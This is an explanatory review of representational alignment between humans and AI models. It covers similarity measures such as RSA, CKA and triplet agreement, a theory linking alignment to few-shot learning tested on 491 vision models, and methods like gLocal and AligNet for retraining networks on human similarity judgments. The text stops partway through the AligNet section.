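# Representational alignment between humans and machines: learning efficiency, values, disagreement and translation

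## What representational alignment is and how it is measured

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a neural network, agree on which things are alike and which are different. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, often under different names. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a meeting between a sixteenth-century alchemist and a twenty-first-century chemist. Both know the same materials intimately, but the alchemist might group mercury with sulphur, as the two principles from which all metals grow, while the chemist classes mercury as a metal and sulphur as a non-metal. When the chemist demonstrates a reaction, the alchemist has no good way to tell which of its features will matter next time. The two would also struggle to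 tell each other what they want, because people describe their wants in terms of categories, and theirs differ.

### Representations, outputs and values

A representation is a system's internal encoding of an object or situation. In a neural network, it is a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit in one layer when the network processes a picture or a sentence. In a brain, it is a pattern of firing across many neurons. Either can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit or neuron. Some researchers doubt that this picture suits brains, because a brain's response to the same sight changes with attention, context and repetition. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes the pragmatic view that an internal response is a representation to the extent that it functions as one in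 the system's behaviour.

Two systems can agree in their outputs without agreeing in their representations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same survey, give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting algorithms that return identical lists but use different steps to produce them. A difference in outputs is more informative than agreement, because it means that the systems differ in their representations, in the process that turns a representation into an answer, or in both.

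Value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accord with what people value, is different from representational alignment. For example, two diners can agree completely about which dishes on a menu are similar and still order different ones.

### Three steps

In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe three steps for measuring representational alignment: finding a way to infer the shape of each system's hidden representations, choosing a measure of agreement, and applying that measure across diverse domains.

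The first step is hard with people because nobody can read their encodings directly, so researchers collect similarity judgments, which are ratings of how alike two items are. With a network, researchers can inspect the activations and calculate the distance between any two of them. They can also ask a language model for similarity ratings. In one study that Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe, people rated pairs of colours from completely dissimilar to completely similar. Researchers gave GPT models the same kind of pairs as hexadecimal colour codes and asked for a number between 0 and 1. A sample answer for a red and a purple was 0.3. The study also covered pitch, loudness, timbre, consonants and taste.

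Rating every pair quickly becomes impractical. A set of 1,854 photographs, the size of the widely used THINGS collection, contains 1,717,731 pairs. The psychologists who gathered judgments on THINGS therefore showed people three photographs at a time and asked for the odd one out. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) use these 4.7 million answers and note that the task copes well with differences in how people use a rating scale. But two people shown the same three photographs agree only about two times in three, which limits how well any model could predict their answers.

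### Four animals, worked by hand

In a made-up example, a person rates the similarity of each pair among four animals from 0 to 1. A researcher then uses a network's activations to compute similarities for the same pairs, which are on a different scale. Each set of numbers fills a similarity matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of items for one system.

| Person | wolf | dog | dolphin | shark |
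|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| dolphin | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| shark | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |

| Network | wolf | dog | dolphin | shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | – | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| dog | 40 | – | 12 | 5 |
| dolphin | 20 | 12 | – | 55 |
| shark | 15 | 5 | 55 | – |

The tables are symmetric, so each holds six distinct numbers. The tables use different scales, so subtracting 0.9 from 40 would be meaningless. They can be compared by ranking the six pairs within each system from most to least alike.

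| Pair | Person's rank | Network's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf–dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dolphin–shark | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–dolphin | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| wolf–dolphin | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| wolf–shark | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| dog–shark | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of pairs and S is the sum of the squared differences. Here that gives 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35), or about 0.77. Identical orderings would score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and exactly reversed ones −1. Pearson's correlation uses the raw numbers instead of the ranks and comes to 0.79. It can pick up finer differences than the rank version if the sizes of the judgments are accurate as well as their order.

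A third measure throws away still more. A triplet is a yes-or-no answer to the question "is A closer to B than to C?", and it carries one bit of information. For n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 distinct triplets, so four animals yield twelve, three for each animal. The person's row for the dolphin gives these: closer to the shark than to the wolf, closer to the shark than to the dog, closer to the dog than to the wolf. The network's row gives the same first two answers and reverses the last. On the other nine triplets the two systems agree. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define representational alignment as the share of matching triplets, here 11/12 or 0.92, and misalignment as the remainder. (An odd-one-out answer supplies two triplets at once: whoever picks the shark from wolf, dog and shark has placed the wolf closer to the dog than to the shark, and the dog closer to the wolf than to the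 shark.)

So the same two matrices score 0.77 on one measure and 0.92 on another. Part of the gap comes from scale, since random guessing would get half the triplets right. The rest arises because a triplet can only compare pairs that share an animal. The most similar pair is wolf and dog for the person, but dolphin and shark for the network. Those pairs have no animal in common, so no triplet compares them.

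### Why the raw encodings need not match

This procedure compares how each system spaces the wolf from the dog, the dolphin and the shark, rather than comparing the person's encoding of a wolf directly with the network's. Suppose one system places wolf, dog and dolphin at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and another places them at (50, 0), (50, 10) and (20, 0). The coordinates differ, but the second layout is the first one rotated by 90 degrees, enlarged tenfold and shifted. Every distance in it is ten times the corresponding distance in the first, so the two are perfectly aligned. Comparing brains with machines would hardly be possible without this indirect method, because a spot in a brain scan, an electrode and a unit in a network have no natural counterparts in one another. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives this reason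 for comparing systems through their matrices.

Comparing systems only by relative distances can mislead. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two systems that carry the same two signals. One devotes 99% of its neurons to the first signal and 1% to the second, and the other does the reverse. Comparing distances makes the systems look very dissimilar, because a different signal dominates the distances in each, but a regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's makes them look identical. The right measure depends on whether the question is what information a system holds or how much of its activity is devoted to that information.

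### From Shepard's scaling to representational similarity analysis

The approach is older than modern neural networks. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard published a method of multidimensional scaling, which represents items as points and places them closer together the more similar people judge them to be. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing two sets of relations among the same objects, an idea they called second-order isomorphism. The rank correlation between the animal matrices is one such comparison.

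Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues brought the idea into neuroscience in 2008 as representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Researchers record each system's response to every item, fill a matrix with the distances between responses (a similarity matrix with the sign reversed), and correlate the entries above the diagonal of one system's matrix with those of the other's. In one of RSA's first uses, as Muttenthaler and colleagues recount, researchers showed monkeys and people the same pictures of objects, recorded the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with brain scanners, and found matching structure in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Studies comparing people with image-recognition networks followed within the decade.

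Machine-learning researchers have added other measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products rather than the tables of distances used in RSA. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best lays one set of points over the other. Linear predictivity is the most permissive of the common measures because it allows any linear transformation when predicting one system from the other.

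### Measuring, bridging, increasing

Sucholutsky and colleagues sort the research into three tasks. The first is measuring alignment, as with the monkeys and people, which usually changes neither system. The second is bridging two spaces, which brings their representations into a common space where researchers can compare or pool them item by item. Neuroscientists do this to combine brain scans from people whose anatomy differs, and engineers do it to connect images with text. Most methods learn the bridge from known pairs, such as a picture and its caption, though some work without such pairs.

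The third task is to increase alignment by changing at least one of the systems. Engineers routinely train a small network to imitate a large one, and neuroscientists have trained image networks to predict human brain responses. Here the alignment score becomes a training target, so the training leaves out whatever the score leaves out. Someone also has to decide which people the machine should resemble, and Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that this choice can introduce biases when it isn't made openly.

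### What the scores depend on

According to the survey, a study of representational alignment involves five choices: the items, the systems, the measurements, any further processing of them, and the function that turns the result into a score. The choice of items needs the most scrutiny. In ordinary photographs shape and texture go together, so a network that relies on texture can look well aligned with people, who rely more on shape. Testing both on an image of a cat with an elephant's skin reveals the difference.

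*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measures how much the choice of categories affects an RSA result. It uses vowels because phoneticians can place any vowel on a plane by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which gives a correct answer that does not depend on the systems being compared. Pre-trained speech models recovered that layout better than simple acoustic features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. But two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The result depended on which categories an analyst used, but not measurably on how many.

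The same experiment shows that an alignment score means little without a baseline. The pre-trained models scored about 0.90 against the true layout. Networks with the same architecture but random weights scored 0.50, so a model can reach that score without having learned anything. A model trained on images scored 0.33.

Vowels are a narrow domain, and the evidence for the largest of these effects comes only from English, but work on images points the same way. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections and found that the similarity between two models on one collection does not carry over uniformly to others. The pattern recurs when models are compared with people. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that turn text and images into vectors agreed only moderately with people's comparative judgments,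 and the kind of mismatch depended more on the structure of the task than on the model.

How a researcher elicits the representations matters as much. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared 21 language models with people on the meanings of abstract words. When the models rated words on given categories, their average RSA score against people was 0.491. When they generated properties for the same 93 words, it was 0.104, so a single score for how human-like a language model's concepts are depends on the task chosen.

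The choice of measure can also affect the results. In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with correlations between rankings of 0.94 or more. Much of that agreement came from easy cases. Among the 16 trained models and acoustic features, in English, the correlation between the RSA and Procrustes rankings fell to 0.635, and these close comparisons are the ones researchers care about. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports a starker case. It scored vision models on how well they matched individual brain regions and on whether their pattern of matches across regions resembled a real brain's. The models that led on the first score often did not lead on the second.

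Linear predictivity scores depend on which system is used to predict the other. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) starts from the finding that models predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict model units. In the paper's baseline network, recordings from monkey cortex explained only 12% of the variation in the model's units. A model may contain most of what the brain region encodes, along with much that the region does not encode.

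Measures that fit a transformation before scoring will sometimes rank the wrong model first. Collecting more data does not fix this, because the fitting itself makes the models more alike. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS judgments, then used each in turn to generate artificial answers with as much noise as real people show. They refitted all 20 models to those answers and checked whether the model that had generated them scored highest. Even with millions of answers to learn from, it did so less than 80% of the time, though guessing would succeed only 5% of the time.

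In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with 35 vision models. RSA and CKA separated models of different design and training more sharply than linear predictivity did. This is some reason to prefer the stricter measures for telling systems apart, though it doesn't show that they measure what matters for a given use.

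Even a reliable score can miss differences between systems. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard RSA does not distinguish close neighbourhoods from the broad layout, so a network that separates animals from tools but muddles the animals may still score well. Networks with similar layouts can also work differently inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of networks to read handwritten digits and pushed the units of one set to specialise in particular digits. When each set was compared with the ordinary networks, the RSA scores were 0.958 and 0.961, which are statistically indistinguishable. Yet the specialised networks had a different internal organisation and read heavily blurred digits less accurately (28% against 32%). These were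 small networks on an easy task, but they show that a high RSA score does not guarantee a common mechanism.

The scores can still be useful, but a claim about alignment should come with its list of items, its measure and an untrained control for comparison. A ranking that holds when the items and measure change deserves far more trust than one that nobody has tested this way.

### The practical claims

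Researchers expect a learner to need fewer examples when its representations match its teacher's, although the theory of Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicts a U-shaped curve on which strongly misaligned learners also do well. An AI system that sorts situations as people do should make fewer harmful mistakes while learning their values, and some researchers call such alignment a precondition for shared values. Knowing whether a disagreement comes from different judgments or from different underlying concepts should help the parties choose a suitable remedy. Translation should be easier between systems whose concepts are arranged in the same way, perhaps even without a dictionary, and conversation should be easier between partners who mean the same things by their words.

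## Learning from few examples: 491 vision models compared with people

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples. A network that groups things as people do should be good at learning categories that people invented, but the early evidence was mixed. In *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) compared 569 vision models with human similarity judgments and found only a weak correlation (r = 0.26) between how closely a model matched people and its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) reported that more accurate vision models did not predict perceived similarity any better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argued that such results could all fit one curve, where learners do well when their representations match a person's very closely or very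 poorly, and worse in between.

### A game with one-bit messages

The argument starts from a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Both know the same n objects, each in their own representation space. Alice then sees a new object that Bob cannot see, and has to tell him where it belongs among the others. She may send only triplets, which are comparisons based on her own space, such as "the new object is closer to the wolf than to the shark." Bob finds the wolf and the shark in his space, draws the line halfway between them, and rules out everything on the shark's side.

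With enough messages Bob can narrow the new object down to one small region. Sixteen objects form 120 pairs, so there are 120 halfway lines, and these cut a plane into at most 6,701 regions. Twelve yes-or-no answers can tell apart only 4,096 possibilities, so in the worst case Alice needs at least 13. Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak worked out in 2011 how this minimum grows: in proportion to d log n, for n objects in d dimensions. With logarithms to base 2, that is 2 × 4 = 8 for sixteen objects in a plane. (The formula describes growth and drops a constant factor, which is why it gives 8 here and not 13.)

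Placing all n objects in d dimensions from scratch takes at least on the order of dn log n triplets, according to *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019). *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) says that about that many are also enough, up to a small error. So when teacher and student agree perfectly, the theoretical minimum is a fair guide to how the number of triplets actually needed grows.

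### The price of disagreement

Now suppose that Bob's space differs from Alice's, so that a share ε of all triplets comes out the other way in his. If he takes her messages at face value, he will rule out the wrong side that often. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a binary symmetric channel, the textbook model of a noisy line that reverses each bit with a fixed probability ε. The capacity of such a line, meaning the most information it can carry per bit sent, is

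C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

H is the uncertainty that remains about each bit after it arrives. At ε = 0.1, H is 0.47, so each triplet conveys about 0.53 useful bits. Alice therefore needs at least d log₂ n / C triplets. For the sixteen objects in a plane, ignoring constants, she has 8 useful bits to convey.

| Share of triplets flipped (ε) | Capacity | Triplets needed for 8 useful bits |
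|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 67 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

The number of messages needed rises steeply with disagreement. A student who disagrees on three triplets in ten needs more than four times as many messages as one who disagrees on one in ten. When Alice and Bob disagree on half of the triplets, her messages carry no more information about his space than coin tosses would.

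As the error rate rises past 0.5, Bob learns faster again because he can reverse messages he knows are mostly wrong. If he knows that nine in ten are wrong in his space, reversing them all leaves one error in ten. Plotting learning speed against alignment therefore gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at chance agreement.

The recovery depends on Bob knowing to reverse the messages. He could find out by having Alice send a few triplets about objects they both already know, but the formula doesn't include this step, and human students might never think of it.

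### How far the proof goes

The printed definition of stochastic misalignment, the version for randomly drawn triplets, mistakenly gives the probability that teacher and student agree, while the proofs require the probability that they disagree. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the capacity is the same at ε as at 1 − ε.

A more serious gap is that the theorem compares lower bounds. A student with a smaller minimum can still finish later, just as a journey that takes at least an hour can turn out longer than one that takes at least two. On a real noisy line, good coding can get close to the minimum. But Alice can't choose her code freely, since she can only send facts about her own space.

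The theorem also assumes that each flip is independent, which is rarely true of differences between two representations. Suppose Bob's space matches Alice's except that he places the shark among the land animals. Nearly all his errors will then involve the shark. Repeating a question won't help him, because he will make the same error each time. But once he learns to ignore the shark, he can do far better than the formula implies. He could therefore need more or fewer questions than the theorem predicts.

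Students on the low-alignment arm of the U-shaped curve disagree with the teacher on most triplets, and such a student is hard to construct. If the teacher places wolves closer to one another than to a chair, a fully reversed student has to place every wolf closer to the chair than to any other wolf. At most five wolves can meet that condition in a plane. Many more can in a network with thousands of dimensions, but it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce that arrangement.

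### Labels as packets of triplets

Vision models learn from labels, so the theory needs a way to convert labels into triplets. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) does this by treating each class as a central point in the space. A hard label names one class. Labelling a picture "tiger" places it closer to the tiger centre than to the centre of any other class, such as zebra or horse, and closer to the tiger centre than any picture with a different label is.

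A soft label spreads probability over several classes, such as 0.7 tiger, 0.2 zebra and 0.1 horse. A learner can also tell from this that the picture is closer to the zebra centre than to the horse centre, which a hard label doesn't show. Sucholutsky and Griffiths later described both kinds of label as packets of one-bit messages. On this view, a student who needs fewer triplets also needs fewer labelled examples, so the U-shaped curve should appear in few-shot learning.

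For n pictures spread evenly over k classes, hard labels yield n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) triplets and soft labels yield kn(k + n − 2)/2. With one picture for each of ten classes, hard labels supply 5% of the possible triplets among the pictures and centres, and soft labels supply 26%. With one picture for each of 100 classes, there are about 3.9 million possible triplets, of which hard labels supply 19,800 (about 0.5%) and soft labels 990,000 (about 25%). The share from hard labels therefore falls sharply as the number of classes grows, while the share from soft labels barely changes.

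These counts overstate the information because the triplets in a packet overlap. A hard label chosen from 100 classes can carry at most 6.6 bits, yet it yields 99 comparisons with class centres alone. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues state that their counts assume a naive learner, one that draws no geometric inferences from one triplet to the next. Their simulations also suggest that soft labels encode information redundantly.

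They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with over a million human annotations. With eight training examples per class, networks trained on hard labels had an average error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) of 2.20, and those trained on detailed soft labels from people had an error of 2.12. As a control, the researchers softened the hard labels mechanically by giving every wrong class the same small probability, which adds no information about any picture. Networks trained on these labels had an error of 2.13. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore probably came from discouraging overconfident answers, and little of it from the extra information in people's labels.

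The two papers also treat errors differently. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues multiply the number of triplets by 1 − ε, which leaves half of them at ε = 0.5 and a tenth at ε = 0.9. This gives a straight decline with no recovery. The U-shaped curve appears only under the channel formula, with a student who knows how unreliable the messages are.

### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 image classifiers from a public library and measured how closely each one matched human similarity judgments. The judgments covered six sets of 120 photographs: animals, fruits, vegetables, cars, furniture and assorted objects. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) had also used these sets. About 1,200 people had given over 425,000 judgments, roughly ten for every pair. The researchers scored each model by Pearson's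 correlation, Spearman's correlation and the share of matching triplets, and averaged each score over the six sets. The Spearman and triplet scores were nearly interchangeable across models (correlation 0.992). The Pearson scores agreed less closely with the triplet scores (0.824) and had the strongest links with performance.

To measure few-shot learning, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on the activations of its second-to-last layer. The task was to classify small photographs from CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, after training on 1 to 80 examples of each class. Networks that classify images better tend to do better on other measures too, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure the link between alignment and few-shot learning after accounting for ImageNet accuracy.

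An ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. To test for a U-shaped relationship, the researchers subtracted the average alignment score from each model's score, divided by the standard deviation and squared the result. The squared score is large for models far from the average in either direction, so a U-shaped relationship produces a positive correlation between the squared score and few-shot accuracy.

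Alignment could predict about 20% of the variance in one-shot learning performance on datasets similar to those used to measure it. The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing, and smaller still on handwritten digits. ImageNet accuracy alone correlated at 0.68 with one-shot accuracy on the CIFAR photographs, or 46% of the variance. An effect of 20% is respectable for a single score based on a few hundred pictures of cars and vegetables, but a developer choosing a model for few-shot work would learn more from its ImageNet accuracy.

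The paper also tested robustness on three harder versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that most models misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, for the five models with the highest alignment, the five nearest the mean and the five with the lowest.

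| Test set | Alignment measure | Highest five | Middle five | Lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Triplets | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Triplets | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Triplets | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% |

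The differences are striking, but each figure averages only five models and is not corrected for ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy correlates with accuracy on the three harder sets at 0.81 to 0.86, and it also has a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment. The top and bottom groups may therefore be more robust than the middle one largely because they contain better classifiers. Across all 491 models, the squared alignment scores correlate with robustness at 0.11 to 0.24, which means they account for at most 6% of the variance.

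Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue in an appendix that resistance to adversarial examples should rise steadily with alignment, so their theory did not predict a U-shaped curve for ImageNet-A. Yet the five least aligned models beat the middle five. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the U appears because researchers measure this kind of robustness by classification accuracy. This explanation could be right, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

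### Does the curve bottom out at chance?

In the theory, the worst student agrees with the teacher on half of all triplets, which is chance level. The analysis subtracts the mean, which puts the low point at the average model instead. These two points coincide only if the average model matches people no better than chance, and the available numbers suggest it does considerably better.

Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues drew nearly all their image models from the same library and tested them on three of the same six sets of pictures. For the 30 best-matching families, they list average correlations with human judgments of between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0 is chance. If similarities followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that a model and people agreed on about two comparisons in three. The list omits the worst families, so it doesn't show how low the scores go, but it includes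 plain older networks such as VGG (about 0.58) and DenseNet (0.47).

More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that, before any training on human judgments, nine vision models averaged 48% accuracy at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

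An appendix by Sucholutsky and Griffiths mentions a group of weak older models with "alignment near 0.5" but doesn't name the measure. If the measure is agreement on triplets, 0.5 would be chance, as the theory requires. It would be ordinary positive agreement if the measure is Pearson's correlation, which the neighbouring appendix uses.

If most of the 491 models have alignment above chance, the theory predicts that more aligned models learn faster. The good results of the least aligned models would then count against the theory, or at least need an explanation other than the reversed messages of the game.

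One family of models probably accounts for part of the U-shaped pattern. BEiT is an image transformer that learns by filling in missing patches of pictures, and every BEiT model in the study had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy. Four of the 491 models are BEiTs, enough to make up most of a "lowest five". Almost all the MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones, had low-to-medium alignment and learned poorly. Almost all the NFNets had high alignment and learned fairly well or very well. Three clusters in these positions can produce a U-shaped curve even if there is no general law relating alignment to few-shot learning.

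The list includes more than fifty versions of EfficientNet and about forty of another design, XCiT, so it holds far fewer than 491 independent observations. P-values that treat every model as independent therefore overstate the certainty. Some models were also trained on much larger datasets than others, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that such training tends to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. A better test would measure alignment from chance instead of from the mean, and check whether the U-shaped relationship remains when each model family is left out in turn.

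A network can learn human categories quickly even when its similarities look very unlike a person's. The most likely explanation is the difference between the two measurements.

The alignment score uses raw distances, which depend mostly on a network's strongest signals. The few-shot classifier learns its own weights, so it can give more weight to weak but useful signals. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues cite an example from Joshua Peterson and colleagues, in which the raw features of one image network explained 37% of the variance in human similarity judgments. Reweighting the features with a regression raised this to 49%, even on pictures not used to fit the regression. BEiT may contain the information needed for few-shot learning in a form that raw distances don't capture.

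This explanation is a conjecture, but it doesn't require reversed messages or agreement below chance. It also weakens the paper's suggestion that developers might get better results by avoiding alignment where high alignment is impractical. Predicting the effect of raising or lowering a model's alignment requires experiments that change it deliberately, not just comparisons of ready-made models. In one such experiment, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) improved few-shot learning with one method, while a more naive method made it worse.

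### What later studies found

Later studies have mostly found that alignment and performance rise together, although the most relevant ones use different tests. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*) measured how well vision models predicted the brain activity of people looking at photographs. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted it better and also resembled one another more. All the relationships they report are monotonic rather than U-shaped.

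Their method is relevant to the BEiT puzzle because they fitted a regression from each model's features to the brain recordings, and a regression can reweight features just as a few-shot classifier can. A model whose useful signals are faint would therefore lose less on this measure than on one based on raw distances. The study doesn't directly refute the U-shaped curve, though, because it used brain activity rather than similarity judgments, and ImageNet accuracy rather than few-shot learning.

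Yu and colleagues also propose a common cause, a representation's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an item's near neighbours vary. Models with a lower estimated local dimension were more accurate, and their representations were closer to the brain's and to one another's. More training data and larger networks both lowered the dimension. If local dimension drives all three, alignment could be a good sign of a capable model without being what makes it capable.

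*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared language models' alignment with people to their scores on five standard benchmarks. Alignment correlated most strongly with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Two further studies compare models with each other instead of with people, and both suggest that the value of alignment depends on the task. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), language models scored higher on tests of general knowledge and school science when their representations were closer to a vision model's. This closeness had no significant link to their scores on mathematical word problems. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) varied how much information was unique to each of two data sources. When the sources largely overlapped,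 better-aligned models performed better. As the unshared information grew, the link weakened, and at one point the less aligned models performed better.

### Where human representations do not help

Likewise, alignment with a person helps a model to the extent that the way that person organises things is relevant to the task. The weak results on handwritten digits may be an example, since the researchers had measured alignment on photographs of everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding, drug design and the analysis of social networks as fields where people perform poorly or where their representations don't fit the problem. A person's sense of which proteins look alike is little help in predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold. A model for that task needs built-in assumptions about geometry and should be aligned with the physics of folding.

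The communication game has this limit by design, because Bob succeeds when he places the new object where Alice places it, whether or not she is right. If Alice is the alchemist who groups mercury with sulphur, a well-aligned Bob will quickly learn incorrect chemistry from her.

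## Retraining vision models to match human similarity judgments

The comparison of 491 ready-made models left open whether human-like representations help a network learn. A better test is to change one network's alignment with people and measure how well it learns before and after. Changing the alignment is relatively easy. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) showed that reweighting a network's features can do it. The effect on learning depends on how researchers fit the network to human similarity judgments.

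### What naive fitting destroys

A network that learns to sort photographs into 1,000 classes has to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but it doesn't have to represent tabbies as more similar to other cats than to raccoons. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to teach networks these similarities using the THINGS dataset, in which people picked the odd one out of three images. The triplets were random, so most of them mix unrelated things, and the answers mainly reflect broad distinctions such as animals versus tools.

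The researchers froze each network and learned a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, from its encoding x of a picture to a new encoding x′. For three pictures i, j and k, the new encodings give three similarities. The predicted probability that people find i and j the most alike, and so pick k as the odd one out, is

p = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

Fitting means choosing W and b so that people's actual answers get high probabilities. The naive version added only a penalty on large entries in W. The table shows results for a large version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

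| Measure | Original | Naive map | Corrected map (gLocal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, new objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Few-shot accuracy, five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The naive map made the network much more human-like but much worse at learning new categories. It hurt learning because it nearly erased differences between similar things, such as an otter and a warthog, whose distance fell from 0.305 to 0.007 or less. When both animals appear in a random triplet, they are usually the similar pair and the third item is something like a stethoscope, so keeping them apart barely improves the fit. Only 12.2% of ImageNet's validation images kept the same nearest neighbour after the mapping.

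The corrected method, called gLocal, minimises three terms together:

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖².

L_global measures how poorly the map fits people's answers. L_local measures how much the map changes each picture's similarities to other pictures, giving the closest ones the most weight. α sets the balance between these two terms. The last term pulls W towards cI, a uniform rescaling that preserves the layout. With this map, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

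The two maps have almost the same alignment score but differ by 22 percentage points in few-shot accuracy, so a high score is not enough to make a network learn quickly.

The gLocal map improved on the original by only about two points on average. It added no information about the pictures, since a linear map can only strengthen some signals and weaken others. The gain was largest on Entity-13 (65.3% to 71.9%), where a classifier is trained on some members of a broad category and tested on others. The gain on textures was under half a point.

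Networks trained only on ImageNet's class labels did worse. With gLocal, ResNet-50 rose from 49.3% to 59.2% on Entity-13 but fell from 48.0% to 44.8% on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. AlexNet, an older network, fell from 26.4% to 19.1% on scenes. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no reweighting could reveal them.

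### Ten million artificial judgments

Teaching a network concepts it lacks requires retraining its internal weights, and the 1,854 photographs in THINGS are too few for that. When researchers retrained two networks directly on the human answers, accuracy with one example per ImageNet class fell below the original level in almost every run. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces AligNet, which avoids the shortage by using a model in place of the human judges.

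The stand-in, or teacher, was SigLIP-So400m, another network trained on images and captions. Much as in 2023, the researchers fitted a linear map from its encodings to the THINGS answers. Because a recorded answer shows what a person chose but not how close the decision was, this time they used a statistical model of the whole dataset to estimate the probability of each possible answer, and fitted the teacher to those probabilities. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement among people limits accuracy to about 66.7%.

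Next they ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped them into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each of the three pairs was the most alike.

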